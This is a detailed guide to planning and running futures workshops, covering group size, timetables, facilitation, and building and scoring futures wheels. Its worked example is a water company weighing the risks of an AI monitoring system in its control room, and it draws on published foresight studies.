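*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of real teams from many countries and disciplines. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* reports that differences such as age, race and gender had a positive but very small average effect on performance. The relationship was more positive in creative work and in research and development, which are closer to a futures workshop than routine tasks are.

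In the typing experiments, people with different information contributed more as their groups grew. This gives a risk manager a better reason than the theorem to use a mixed group. It is also a reason to choose participants for what they know, rather than assume that a group will cover the subject because its members differ in age or background.

### Recommended numbers

The guides differ in what they count. Some give a number for the whole session, some for each working group, and some for both. The table covers these sessions:

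- SWOT analysis, in which a group lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.
- Policy stress-testing, in which groups check a plan against several scenarios.
- Backcasting, in which a group works backwards from a preferred future to the present.
- The futures wheel, scenarios and Delphi, which earlier sections introduced.
- A European Commission workshop on how crises combine, from Whyte, Trainauskiene and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Exploration Workshop*.

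Four other sources give figures. *Scenarios* (2024) is another British government worksheet. Capacity4dev's *Youth4Foresight Toolkit* (2024) is a European Union guide for youth advisory groups, and Alberta CoLab's *Future Wheel* is from a Canadian provincial government. *Secrets to Workshop Success* is a collection of tips from the Pacific Community (SPC), a development organisation.

| Type of session | Whole session | Each working group | Who recommends it |
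|---|---|---|---|
| Futures wheel | At least 6 | No figure | Government Office for Science |
| Futures wheel | No figure | 4 to 8 | *Futures Wheels* |
| Futures wheel | Several groups for robust results | 4 to 6 | Bengston |
| Futures wheel | No figure | 4 to 7 | Muench and colleagues |
| Futures wheel | No figure | 3 to 8 | Capacity4dev |
| Futures wheel | 2 to 20 | No figure | Alberta CoLab |
| Scenarios | At least 8 to 12 | 4 to 8 | Government Office for Science for the session, *Scenarios* for the groups |
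| SWOT analysis | Up to 12 | Usually one group | Government Office for Science |
| Delphi | 12 to 16 | Experts answer separately | Government Office for Science |
| Policy stress-testing | Up to 16 | 8 | Government Office for Science |
| Backcasting | 8 to 16 | Smaller groups if there are enough facilitators | Government Office for Science |
| Combined crises | No figure | 6 to 8 | Whyte and colleagues |
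| Foresight workshops in general | No figure | At least 10 | SPC |

Most of these figures rest on practitioners' experience. SPC says its tips come from running its own workshops. The Government Office for Science gives practical reasons, for example that more than 16 people find it hard to reach consensus in a stress test. Neither Bengston nor Muench and colleagues cite an experiment for their group sizes. The figures still deserve some weight, because people who have watched many groups notice when one goes quiet. But a planner need not worry about the difference between seven and eight people.

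The comparison between groups of about five and about ten has better support. In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000), 150 students discussed a plagiarism case for about 20 minutes, in ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student ranked 13 issues by importance before the discussion, then ranked them again according to what the group had said and agreed. In the groups of five, students' second rankings were closest to those of the people they had exchanged turns with, and the person who talked most had no special influence. In the groups of ten, students' rankings moved towards those of the person who talked most, regardless of whom they had exchanged turns with.

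Fay and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that four or five people do most of the talking in discussions of ten or more. This counts against SPC's minimum of ten, if SPC means ten in each group, as its wording suggests. SPC wants enough people in a group to hear diverse opinions, but several small groups can provide that diversity by pooling their results. However, the students in the experiment had no stake in the case and no bosses in the room, and the experiment compared only two group sizes, so it does not show whether six is better than eight.

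There is also evidence for combining several small groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then formed groups of five and took one minute per question to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, which made averaging across groups more accurate. These questions had correct numerical answers, unlike a list of future risks, so the result is most useful when groups estimate or rate something. It also suggests keeping groups apart until each has finished.

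### Total attendance and time to speak

Total attendance and working-group size are separate decisions, because attendance determines how much knowledge the company brings together and group size determines how much of it people have time to share. Bengston describes exercises with hundreds of participants, all working in small groups at the same time.

Suppose the water company allows 30 minutes for discussion. If all 24 people sit in one circle, each has 75 seconds to speak, which is enough to describe one risk but not to answer a question about it. If they split into four groups of six that talk at the same time, each person has five minutes.

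These averages assume that nobody pauses and everyone speaks for the same length of time. In the circle of 24, a few confident people would probably use most of the half hour.

Groups of four would give each person seven and a half minutes, but the company would need six facilitators instead of four, and each group would lack two of the six kinds of participant. Groups of eight would need only three facilitators but would cut each person's time to under four minutes. Six is also the only size within both Bengston's range and that of Whyte and colleagues. Participants won't hear what the other groups say, so the day needs time for reporting back.

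### The day in four groups of six

Each group gets one person of each kind. The risk manager should draw up the groups beforehand, as SPC and Muench et al. both advise, and put people in different groups from their line managers. Everyone receives the scoping question and the one-page description of the change two weeks before the workshop.

| Time | Activity | Who works together |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | Welcome, scoping question, supplier's explanation and questions | Everyone |
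| 9.50 | Each person writes down risks in silence | Individuals |
| 10.00 | Introductions | Groups of six |
| 10.10 | Futures wheel | Groups of six |
| 11.40 | Break | |
| 11.55 | Scoring the wheel | Groups of six |
| 12.30 | Lunch | |
| 13.30 | Gamestorming exercise to find and sort risks | Groups of six |
| 14.15 | Pre-mortem | Groups of six |
| 15.00 | Break | |
| 15.15 | Each group reports for five minutes, then discussion | Everyone |
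| 15.55 | Private vote, and what happens to the results | Everyone |
| 16.15 | Close | |

The silent writing comes before any group work, so the company has a record of what each person thought before hearing the others. The supplier's staff leave at 9.50.

The futures wheel needs the longest slot. *Futures Wheels* allows ten minutes for each ring, which suits a quick introduction to the method, but a group that filled a third ring with 125 consequences in that time would spend about five seconds on each. Muench and colleagues allow 25 to 30 minutes a ring, first for writing notes and then for making sure everyone understands them, so three rings take 75 to 90 minutes.

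The timetable contains five and a quarter hours of work, a little more than the four and a half hours that Whyte and colleagues spread over a day from 10am to 4pm. If the company has to finish earlier, the risk manager should drop the whole gamestorming exercise rather than shorten every activity by ten minutes, so that the groups still complete a scored wheel and a pre-mortem.

### The facilitator's job

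The Commission's two guides call for one facilitator per group, and the Government Office for Science gives the same ratio for several of its tools. The water company therefore needs four, plus someone to run the day and keep time. These five are in addition to the 24 participants, because facilitators do not argue for an outcome. Where possible, SPC adds a note-taker to support the main facilitator. In the Commission's guides, Muench and colleagues say that prior experience helps but is not necessary, while Whyte and colleagues want experienced facilitators who have also trained for the session. The wheel is the simpler exercise, which may explain the difference. The company could use staff from departments that the decision does not affect and give them a trial run the week before.

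During the session, facilitators should hold back their own ideas. Muench and colleagues advise them not to give examples, because an example can steer the results, and to use guiding questions when a group stalls. If a facilitator opens with a cyberattack as an example, participants will probably concentrate on cyberattacks.

People who work within today's rules may also need help imagining different ones. The Government Office for Science suggests asking them to describe their own lives in thirty years, or to trace the developments that led to the present. A long-serving operator could describe the control room of twenty years ago to remind the others how much can change.

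**Senior people.** A director who speaks first can silence a table without meaning to. SPC recommends mixing levels of seniority in each group, which spreads knowledge but puts junior staff beside people with power over their careers. Whyte and colleagues tell facilitators to address dominant personalities and hierarchy so that everyone can be heard. Fay and colleagues' results suggest that small groups help, although dominance in their experiment meant talking the most rather than holding a senior post.

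The water company's facilitators could collect written notes before anyone speaks, read them out without names and ask the manager at each table to comment last. SPC's rule that an idea belongs to the group once someone has raised it would also help. When people disagree, SPC advises the facilitator to write up both arguments in the participants' own words, where everyone can see them. Two notes reading "nobody will remember how to do it by hand" and "we can drill for that twice a year" are more useful to the risk manager than a compromise. If the operations director's presence would still inhibit the operators, the risk manager can interview them beforehand and bring their anonymous answers to the tables.

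**Utopian and dystopian talk.** The Government Office for Science warns that futures discussions often become too rosy or too bleak, when the real future will probably be a mixture. If one group thinks the AI system will poison the city, the facilitator can ask what would be going well in that future. If another thinks the system will catch every fault, the facilitator can ask about the downside. The office still wants groups to consider extreme ideas, so these questions are meant to add to them, not dismiss them.

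People also disagree about which futures are good. The office's example is "cutting red tape", which some people see as efficient and others as removing safeguards. A finance manager could see having one operator in a control room at night as a saving, while the operator sees it as a danger, and the facilitator should record both views. Muench and colleagues plan for this disagreement in their workshop by assigning half of each group to argue as enthusiasts for the change and the other half as opponents.

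Online sessions take longer. *Scenarios* allows 20 minutes online for a scenario that takes groups 15 minutes in a room. If all of the water company's activities slowed in the same proportion, five and a quarter hours of work would become seven, and the risk manager would do better to hold two half-day sessions. The same worksheet recommends that a lone facilitator run at most two online groups, because moving between breakout rooms is slower than walking between tables.

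*Scenarios* also suggests that a whole-room exercise, such as choosing names for scenarios, works with up to 20 people in person or 15 online. With 24 participants the company is over both limits, so the full group should only hear reports, discuss them and vote. Participants need a short introduction to the online whiteboard or a how-to guide in advance. Muench and colleagues suggest separate meeting links for each group if the software has no breakout rooms, and SPC asks people to keep their cameras on because it encourages them to talk to one another.

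## Running a futures wheel step by step

Jerome Glenn devised the futures wheel in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. The University of Massachusetts spread it through workshops on curriculum design, and futurist trainers and consultants soon adopted it. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2009) calls the method a kind of structured brainstorming. The facilitator draws a short spoke from each consequence to whatever produced it, and the group adds rings of consequences until it has a useful picture.

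Each of the water company's four groups has 90 minutes for its futures wheel. A workable division is five minutes on the centre, 20 on the first ring, 25 each on the second and third, and 15 at the end for links and corrections. The guides give the same outline but differ on several choices.

### Writing the centre

"AI in the control room" would make a poor centre for the wheel, because one participant might picture a chatbot that drafts shift reports and another a system that runs the pumps. The company could instead write, "From next April, the supplier's AI system monitors every control-room reading, day and night, and calls an operator when something looks wrong." This wording specifies what changes and when, and makes clear that the system alerts operators but does not run the pumps.

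Participants then have to treat the central change as a fact. One of the fixed rules in Joel Barker's version of the method, which Bengston, DeVaney and colleagues used in *Using the Implications Wheel in Horizon Scanning*, is to assume that this change is happening and will continue. The water company needs this rule because its board has not yet decided on the purchase. An operator who opposes the purchase will contribute more by working out its consequences than by arguing against it.

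Some facilitators prepare people for this with a short exercise. Muench and colleagues spend half an hour on an imaginary newspaper article, with a headline, a picture and the views of supporters and opponents. The Government Office for Science asks participants to imagine that the change has already happened. The water company's groups have only 90 minutes in total, so they could just write a single headline from ten years ahead.

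Groups can also prepare by recording what caused the change. Policy Horizons Canada's *Cascade Diagram Exercise (for a change driver)* (2016), a guide from the Canadian government's foresight unit, allows 15 minutes to discuss the change and its causes. The facilitator writes the causes to the left of the centre and the consequences to the right. Glenn's "Version 3" of the wheel has separate areas for historical forces, present conditions and future consequences, and he suggests giving each to a different team. This version captures more of what people want to say, but it takes longer and is hard to draw on flat paper.

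The water company needs only a short list of causes, which the risk manager can put on the one-page description that participants receive beforehand. It might include "experienced operators are retiring" and "the company struggles to recruit for nights". The list will later help the group separate the AI system's effects from what would have happened anyway.

### Finding the first ring

The facilitator now asks what would follow directly from the centre. Bengston defines "directly" as without any intervening event. "The company cuts the night shift" counts, but "A district loses water for a day" does not, because several other things have to go wrong first. People find this distinction harder than it sounds. In the exercise run by Bengston and colleagues, many of the 32 first-order consequences that participants proposed did not follow directly from the centre.

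Bengston has participants offer ideas in turn, but waiting to speak reduces a group's output. Policy Horizons Canada suggests quiet rounds of writing sticky notes, which it says quieter participants often appreciate. Writing suits the water company better because its participants already have the risks they wrote down alone at 9.50. Many of those notes will describe second- or third-order consequences, which the facilitator can set aside until the group reaches the right ring.

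**Free or required domains.** Glenn was dissatisfied with his original wheel because it did not always produce a wide enough range of consequences. Economists, for example, tended to focus on economic effects more than cultural or environmental ones. His "Version 2", which he has used in training since the late 1970s, requires the group to agree on a list of domains in advance and consider each one. Muench and colleagues use five, known as STEEP: social, technological, economic, environmental and political. Each participant writes one or two notes for each domain, and the group keeps the two most interesting in each.

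The requirement stops a group from considering only its own specialism, but it also produces filler, because people with nothing to say under "political" will write something anyway. STEEP suits a change in society better than a change in one control room. Glenn says that the purpose of the analysis should determine the areas, so the water company could use its own: staff and skills, supply and water quality, data and security, contract and cost, customers, and the river. Its groups could write freely for five minutes and then use the list to look for gaps. That order keeps the breadth of Version 2 and avoids most of the filler.

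**A prepared first ring.** According to Bengston, a leadership team sometimes writes the first ring before the session to save time and make sure it covers the main areas. The water company's risk manager could draw on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for operators of essential services from two cybersecurity agencies, CISA in the United States and the Australian Signals Directorate. It warns of models that drift over time until they no longer match the plant, and of people bypassing safety processes.

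The list of risks a group starts from affects what it finds. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams build futures wheels from prepared lists of risks. Some teams received a list produced by 45 AI practitioners. The others received one from a network of AI agents that played different stakeholders, and identified more risks overall, including more that affected society as a whole. Every team started from a prepared list, so the study does not show whether this works better than having the group write its own.

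The water company has a particular reason to let its groups write their own ring, because operators know things that the risk manager does not. A prepared ring would steer them away from those things at the start. The facilitator can keep the risk manager's entries in an envelope and bring out any that the group has missed.

A similar caution applies to using an AI model during the session. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 participants used futures wheels, among other methods. AI assistance improved the results when teams assessed a companion chatbot, but helped little when they assessed a system for allocating donated kidneys. The paper recommends that during early idea generation AI offer hints rather than answers, and only when the group is stuck. A water company's control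 room is closer to the kidney case because it is also specialised.

**Choosing what to keep.** The group cannot develop every note. Policy Horizons Canada asks for about eight first-order consequences, because a wider first ring leaves less time to look further ahead. Bengston and colleagues kept five of their 32, choosing entries that followed directly from the centre and covered different areas. Five also suits the water company's 90 minutes. The facilitator should keep the other notes on a separate sheet, since an undeveloped risk may still belong in the register.

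### Deciding which entries to accept

Glenn describes two ways to handle doubtful entries. The group can list consequences quickly, with little or no evaluation, and later edit the wheel to make it more realistic. Or it can discuss each consequence first and enter it only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal, who wrote about the method in 1981, called this second approach the "rule of unanimity". He argued that a wheel leads quickly to unexpected consequences, and that without some restriction a group will reach conclusions too speculative to be useful.

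The rule also makes people explain themselves. An operator who has to persuade a finance manager that practice matters will describe the night when it did. Govers and colleagues used a version of the rule in their workshops, adding a first-order consequence only when everyone agreed it was plausible.

But the rule is too strict for finding neglected risks. It gives each person a veto, including the director whose project is under discussion. Honest mistakes would also remove many sound entries. Suppose each of six people has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a sound consequence implausible, and they judge independently. The chance that all six accept it is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the group would lose nearly half of its sound entries. The losses would probably be heaviest among consequences that only one person knows enough to recognise.

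Muench and colleagues say that this stage is for gathering ideas, not building consensus. Policy Horizons Canada tells anyone who disagrees with a point to propose an alternative, and the note-taker records both. The water company could accept every note while people are writing and check each ring when it is complete. For each doubtful note, the facilitator would ask how it could follow from the one before. If anyone, including its author, can explain the link, the note stays, with a question mark if others still doubt it. Otherwise it comes off.

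### The second and third rings

For the second ring, the facilitator points to each first-order consequence in turn and asks what would follow if it happened. Glenn tells the group to forget the item in the middle at this stage, as do Muench and colleagues. A group that keeps looking at the centre will go on listing its direct effects, which belong in the first ring.

Suppose one of the water company's groups chose these five first-order consequences. The table follows each of them along one chain.

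| First-order consequence | One second-order consequence | One third-order consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The company cuts the night shift from two operators to one | Operators lose practice in manual control | A supplier outage becomes a supply interruption |
| The system spots small leaks days earlier than operators did | Crews repair more leaks by day, before they burst | The company stops paying crews to wait on call at night |
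| Operators stop checking the old alarm panel | Nobody notices when the system misreads a faulty sensor | A reservoir runs low and 2,000 homes lose pressure |
| The supplier's engineers can see the live readings | An intruder in the supplier's network can see which pumps are out of service | The company has to report a breach that began at another firm |
| The supplier stores the company's fault records | The company cannot change supplier without losing years of records | The supplier raises its price at renewal, and the company pays |

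The facilitator has to check that each link makes sense. In the first chain, it is unclear why a smaller night shift would leave operators with less practice, since the one who remains might get more. An operator could explain that staff practise at night, when demand is low, by taking a pump off automatic control while a colleague watches the other screens. One person on shift cannot do both. This would explain the link and tell the group something the risk manager did not know.

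The last step needs a different check, because lost practice makes a supplier outage worse rather than causing one. Operators who could once have run the works by hand for six hours no longer can. The risk therefore depends on a second event, and the group should include both in the entry: "When the supplier's system fails, operators cannot take over and homes lose water." The company could not have seen this risk by looking at only the night shift or only the supplier.

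The same first-order consequence leads to four second-order consequences besides the lost practice. If the operator falls ill, the control room is empty. Experienced staff who depended on night pay resign. The company has money for another day engineer. The remaining operator has nobody to check a decision with at 3 a.m.

**Finishing each ring.** Bengston says a group should complete every first-order consequence before starting the second ring, and every second-order consequence before starting the third. If people follow one chain to its end, they think linearly and produce poorer insights. They are also likely to spend most of the session on the first chain someone mentions.

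When Benckendorff (2008) tested the method with three groups discussing the future of tourism, constant reminders to follow the rule about rings interrupted the conversation, and people built less on one another's remarks. As a compromise, Policy Horizons Canada suggests that when someone describes a whole chain of events, the facilitator write it down as told, then bring the group back to the first ring to look for other paths.

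A futures wheel grows quickly because each entry leads to about five more. The wheel that Bengston and colleagues built had 5, 25 and 125 entries in its three rings, or 155 in all. Starting with the ten entries that Muench and colleagues' procedure produces would give rings of 10, 50 and 250 at the same rate. The outer ring holds most of the entries because of this multiplication, so its size is not evidence that distant effects matter most.

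A group cannot discuss 125 notes in the 25 minutes it has for the third ring. Policy Horizons Canada therefore suggests voting, as the wheel grows, on which entries to develop. Voting saves a lot of time, but may generate less information and restrict the brainstorming. Alternatively, it suggests building the wheel over two sessions and voting between them.

Another drawback of voting is that groups tend to prefer familiar ideas. The water company's groups could limit this by choosing two second-order entries from each of the five branches, so that every branch continues into the third ring. Ten entries with five consequences each make a third ring of 50, which leaves half a minute for each note. The finished wheel has 80 entries, including the 15 second-order consequences that the group did not develop.

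### Causal steps or periods of time

The guides define the rings differently. Glenn places a consequence in the third ring if it is three causal steps from the centre. *Futures Wheels*, the British worksheet, places it there if it arrives five to fifteen years later or more. The toolkit from the same office marks its diagram at one year, two to three years, three to five and five to twenty. The causal and time definitions put a consequence in the same ring only if each causal step takes a few years.

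A consequence's order often doesn't match how soon it happens. In the third row of the table, operators could stop checking the old alarm panel on the day the system starts, a sensor could fail on Wednesday, and homes could lose pressure on Thursday, which is a third-order consequence within a week. On the worksheet, all three would go in the first-year ring, with nothing to show that one led to another. The company would lose the most useful part of the chain, its first step, which it could prevent by keeping somebody assigned to the old panel.

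Slow direct effects cause the opposite problem. The end of a ten-year contract follows directly from the purchase, but the worksheet places it in the outer ring. There it should follow from some event in years two to five, so a group that keeps to the diagram has to invent one.

Reading the rings as steps of cause and effect can obscure the relative timing of consequences, which Glenn lists as a weakness. The board needs to know the timing because it must deal with the alarm panel before the system starts but has several years to plan manual drills. Muench and colleagues try to keep both cause and timing by requiring a direct cause-and-effect link and giving each ring a time frame, such as five years. The fast chain still doesn't fit, and three five-year rings would run past the water company's ten-year horizon.

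The simplest solution is to use the rings for causal steps and write the expected timing on each note, such as "first week" or "year 4". This way nobody has to invent an event, and the risk manager can later sort the notes by date.

The ring number is partly arbitrary, even as a count of causal steps. If the group inserted "operators no longer need to watch the screens at night" before "the company cuts the night shift", every later entry in that chain would move out by one ring, though nothing about the company would have changed. The company should therefore not treat third-order consequences as less urgent than first-order ones.

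### Adding links between branches

So far the wheel is a tree, in which each entry has one cause. Real consequences often have several, so participants spend the last 15 minutes adding the others. Glenn shows a wheel that the futurist David Snyder drew while advising the US National Security Agency about its software costs. In this wheel, a need for more software funding is a first step from the centre, a second step through dependence on contractors and a third step through rising costs. Snyder wrote this need once and used single, double and triple lines for the first, second and third steps.

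The water company's wheel has similar cases. Operators lose practice because the night shift is smaller and because they handle fewer alarms by hand once the system filters them. Drills on quiet nights would address only the first cause.

Some consequences appear only when two branches are combined. Policy Horizons Canada suggests asking "If this and this both happen, are there any new consequences of importance?" to revive a stale discussion. Every group in a risk workshop should ask it. In the table, one branch leaves a single operator at night and another leaves no repair crew on call. If both happen and a main bursts at 2 a.m., one person has to find the fault, warn customers and wake somebody who can fix it.

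Links can also form a loop. In Glenn's example, more highways bring more drivers, who cause more congestion, which leads to more highways. At the water company, operators who have lost practice may trust the system more and intervene less, and so lose even more practice. It is useful to mark loops on the sheet, because a small problem inside one can grow without any further cause.

Benckendorff's groups had no time to review their finished wheels, and he recommends that others make time for it. Participants can then add and delete entries, correct the wording and draw missing links.

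### Comparing the groups' wheels

The Government Office for Science recommends that breakout groups build their own wheels, then compare them and combine them into one. On its worksheet, each group presents one chain in five minutes, and everyone then discusses what surprised them and who might win or lose. The water company's groups could do this during the reports at 15.15. Posting the wheels on the wall over lunch would let people read the other groups' work first.

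All four groups should use the same centre because the water company needs to compare their results. Benckendorff suggests giving groups different centres, which covers more ground, when nobody needs to make that comparison. The four wheels will still differ, since, as Muench and colleagues point out, repeating the exercise with other people can give different results. If three groups independently write that operators lose practice, the risk manager learns that the concern does not depend on one talkative person. If only one group writes that the supplier would hold the fault records, the reason may simply be that its contracts lawyer was the only person who had read the draft contract.

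The combined wheel should keep any contradictions between the groups' wheels. One group may write that the system makes night work calmer, and another that working alone makes it more stressful. Both could be true of different operators, or the effect could depend on how the company runs the shift. Glenn's National Security Agency example contained both "more control" and "less control", and he argues that such pairs can reveal a critical issue, namely that managers could react to the same event in different ways. These pairs tend to get lost when the combined wheel is tidied, so the risk manager should photograph the four original wheels before combining them.

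### How wheels go wrong

A first-ring note that reads "homes lose water" skips the events that would have to happen first. A note has skipped a step if its author can't explain the link in one sentence without mentioning another event. Filling in the missing steps is useful because those are where the company can act. A manager can do little about "AI leads to water shortages" but can do something about an operator who has not run a pump by hand since last year.

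The United Nations Development Programme's *Introduction to the Futures Wheel* warns against words such as "affects", "changes" and "impacts". A vague entry produces even vaguer ones in the next ring, so the guide recommends saying what changes, how and for whom. "Staff are affected" gives participants little to build on, while "operators over 55 take early retirement" leads them to ask who will train the recruits. KnowledgeWorks' *Futures Wheel* suggests writing each consequence as a news headline.

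**Only negative entries.** People who come to find risks will mostly write negative consequences. UNDP asks for at least one positive and one negative consequence in every layer. This is possible even with a gloomy topic. When Bengston and colleagues explored growing apathy towards the environment, participants scored 67 of the 155 entries as positive. A wheel with no benefits leaves out the reason the board wants the system, and it misses harm that begins as a benefit. In the table, the loss of the night repair crews starts with earlier leak detection, which everybody would welcome.

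**Tangled diagrams.** Glenn calls these "intellectual spaghetti". Benckendorff's three groups had this problem when they tried to cover 11 or 12 trends in 100 minutes. They produced 559 entries in total, with chains up to five levels deep. Benckendorff warns that without skilled facilitation such chains can drift too far from the topic to be relevant, and he recommends no more than five or six trends. The water company's wheel has only one centre, but the groups can still tangle it by adding links too early. A facilitator can check by picking an outer note and asking someone to trace it back to the centre with a finger.

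Glenn warns that a group may mistake things that occur together for cause and effect. He originally asked what "necessarily" went with the centre of the wheel, and he accepts that the modern question, what happens next, assumes more about causes than anyone can know. At the water company, experienced operators are already retiring. If skills decline after the system arrives, the group may blame the system for a loss that retirement would have caused anyway. The facilitator can ask whether each important entry would still happen if the board rejected the purchase. If it would, the company needs to deal with that risk whatever the board decides.

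People can mistake the wheel's possibilities for predictions. This usually happens after the workshop, when someone writing a summary changes "could" to "will". A completed wheel makes the mistake easy because each chain reads like a story in which every step seems reasonable. Suppose three steps lead from the purchase to a supply interruption, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the one before it has happened. The whole chain then has about a 51% chance. At 50% a step, the figure falls to about 13%.

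Those figures apply to only one of several chains that can lead to a supply interruption. Another involves the faulty sensor in the third row of the table. A supply interruption is therefore more likely than any single chain that leads to it.

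## Scoring a futures wheel, and what completed wheels have shown

A completed futures wheel shows every consequence on the same small note, whether it would leave thousands of homes without water or slightly inconvenience one department. Joel Barker, the American futurist behind the Implications Wheel, added a stage in which participants give each consequence one score for desirability and another for likelihood. Researchers at the US Forest Service have run several of these exercises and published the scores.

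### The two scales

*Finding the Future Faster with the Implications Wheel®* (Barker and Kenny, 2012) gives a phrase for every point on its desirability and likelihood scales. Desirability runs from −5, "extremely undesirable", to +5, "extremely desirable". A score of −1 is "a nag", 0 is neither good nor bad, and +1 is "better than nothing". Likelihood runs from 1, "highly unlikely to occur", through 5, "50/50", to 9, "highly likely".

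The facilitator should put the scale's phrases on the wall, because people could easily rank some of them differently. For example, 6 is "likely" and 7 is "fairly likely", although many people would put "fairly likely" lower.

Groups score a catastrophe −50 and a triumph +50, both outside the desirability scale, so that a disaster does not look only slightly worse than a bad outcome. These scores make averages useless. If one of the water company's four groups scored an entry −50 and the other three scored it −4, the average would be −15.5, which corresponds to nothing on the scale. The risk manager should report such an entry as one catastrophe and three scores of −4.

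### Point of view and disagreement

Desirability depends on who is judging. Schreier (2005), in *Evaluating a Simulation with a Strategic Exploration Tool*, points out that personnel managers and unions could score the same entry very differently, so a group has to agree on a point of view before it starts. The Forest Service groups scored their wheels from the viewpoint of public land managers, although many participants were research scientists.

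The water company's groups could score each consequence from the company's position, based on its duty to supply safe water. "The company cuts the night shift from two operators to one" might then get −2, whereas a finance manager thinking about the budget would give it +3 and an operator thinking about the job would give it −4. Likelihood scores should not vary with the scorer's role. If operators and managers disagree about how likely the cut is, one group probably knows something the other does not, and the facilitator should ask what it is.

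Bengston notes that different stakeholder groups can score the same wheel. Barker and Kenny suggest overlaying two sets of scores to find disagreements, and also asking outsiders to score as they think the organisation would. After the workshop, the water company's operators could score a few entries as they imagine the directors would. If the operators expect the directors to welcome a one-person night shift but the directors give it −4, the company has a misunderstanding to clear up before the system arrives.

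Group members discuss each entry and agree on a score. Anyone who still disagrees can submit their own score as a minority report, and the analysts present both scores. Without minority reports, an agreed score of 0 could mean that nobody cares about the entry or that half the group loves it and half hates it. At the water company, the lone dissenter may be the only person at the table who has worked a night shift. Writing scores down before discussion would help, because people then have to explain a number they have already chosen.

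The water company's groups have 35 minutes to score 80 entries, or 26 seconds per entry, which is too short to agree on two numbers. The Forest Service groups had only about 30 entries to score because each took one branch of the wheel. The water company wants to compare whole wheels from every group, so its groups need a shortcut. Each person could spend five minutes silently marking the entries that would be very good or very bad. If that left 25 entries, the group would have more than a minute for each. People should mark by desirability alone at this stage, because marking by likelihood would remove the rare, severe events that the workshop is meant to find.

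### Selecting the entries that matter

Forest Service researchers pick out two kinds of entry. A "likely strong negative" has a desirability of −4 or −5 and a likelihood of 7 to 9. It calls for action to make the event less likely or less harmful. An "unlikely strong positive" has a desirability of +4 or +5 and a likelihood of 1 to 3, and managers could try to make it more likely.

Suppose one of the water company's groups gave these scores.

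| Entry | Desirability | Likelihood | Forest Service category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier outage becomes a supply interruption | −5 | 7 | Likely strong negative |
| The company spends the saving from the night shift on another day engineer | +4 | 3 | Unlikely strong positive |
| Nobody notices when the system misreads a faulty sensor | −5 | 5 | None |
| An intruder in the supplier's network can see which pumps are out of service | −5 | 2 | None |
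| Crews repair more leaks by day, before they burst | +4 | 8 | None |

The second row is useful because the board could make it happen by promising the money in advance. The last row needs no special effort, since the group already expects it. But the categories also leave out the sensor and the intruder, which are as bad as the supplier outage. Both belong on any list of risks because they are extremely undesirable and have an even chance of happening.

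The catastrophe score partly fills this gap, because Barker and Kenny pick out entries that score 50 whatever their likelihood. For a risk assessment, the simplest fix is to keep every entry scored −4 or below and use likelihood only to sort them.

### The Forest Service studies

*Anticipating cascading change in land use* (Bengston, Dockry and Shifley, 2018) explored the slow ageing of forests in the northern United States, where almost 60% of the forest is between 40 and 80 years old and few stands are young or very old. The researchers held workshops in Minnesota, Ohio and Pennsylvania for 70 forestry professionals and support staff, in 13 groups of five or six. To save time, the researchers wrote the five first-order consequences in advance, with advice from forestry experts. These included a continued loss of young forest, less resilience to storms and pests, and a growing public belief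 that forests should look old. Each group took one of the five, worked out what might follow, and scored the results.

The groups produced 65 second-order and 319 third-order consequences. They scored about 64% of these as undesirable, 25% as desirable and 10% as neutral. There were 108 likely strong negatives and only five unlikely strong positives.

Some chains went well beyond forestry. One group reasoned that less resilient forests would make timber supplies uncertain, and that schools in timber-mill towns would then decline. They scored this decline −4 for desirability and 7 for likelihood. Other chains led from undesirable consequences to desirable ones. In one, the loss of young forest reduced the cover of aspen and similar species, which in turn reduced invasions by plants that thrive on disturbed ground.

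The researchers considered most of the unlikely strong positives either minor or based on doubtful reasoning. One was that denser tree cover could reduce illegal marijuana plantations. The researchers suggested inviting people from outside forestry, who would not assume from the start that the trend was bad. The water company's outsiders could likewise help identify good effects as well as bad ones.

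The two triumphs were a new technology that mitigates climate change and a chance to create a forest better suited to a changing climate. The technology followed from an increase in research funding, which the group had given a likelihood of only 2.

Many consequences appeared only once, including 20 of the 65 second-order entries and 135 of the 319 third-order ones. The researchers value these because they tend to come from people with unusual perspectives and may not have occurred to planners. This is a reason to run several groups, but an entry can also be unique because nobody else thought it worth writing down.

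In *Anticipating Cascading Change in Forests*, Bengston, Dockry and Shifley report on a single exercise held in November 2014, in which 25 professionals produced 25 second-order and 121 third-order consequences. They acknowledge that many of the unique entries had little relevance for forest managers, although some were useful. The exercise used the same five first-order consequences as the larger study, and several of the same entries appear in both reports. It was therefore probably one of the three workshops and should not count as separate confirmation.

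The 2019 exercise on public apathy towards the environment was smaller. The participants were the seven authors, who had several days to contribute online to each ring, at times that suited them. Of their 155 entries, 27 were likely strong negatives and none was an unlikely strong positive. In one chain, companies take on more environmental leadership, wealthy people buy large tracts of land as a status symbol, and many farmers and ranchers can no longer afford their land.

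Both catastrophes in that exercise came from one branch, in which apathy spreads from the United States to Europe and the rest of the Americas, countries exploit natural resources without restraint, and widespread environmental collapse causes public panic. Bengston and colleagues call the exercise exploratory because it had so few participants. The exercise shows that people can build and score a wheel without meeting, although they lose the conversation they would have in a meeting.

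### What the totals prove

Reports on futures wheels tend to begin with the number of consequences, which in these studies mostly reflects the instructions, because the researchers asked for about five entries from each branch. In the 2018 study, 13 groups wrote 65 second-order consequences, an average of five per group, and 319 third-order consequences, six fewer than five for each second-order one. The 2014 exercise produced 121 of the 125 third-order entries this pattern predicts, and the 2019 exercise matched it exactly. A group asked for three entries per branch would have produced far fewer, and its wheel might have been just as useful.

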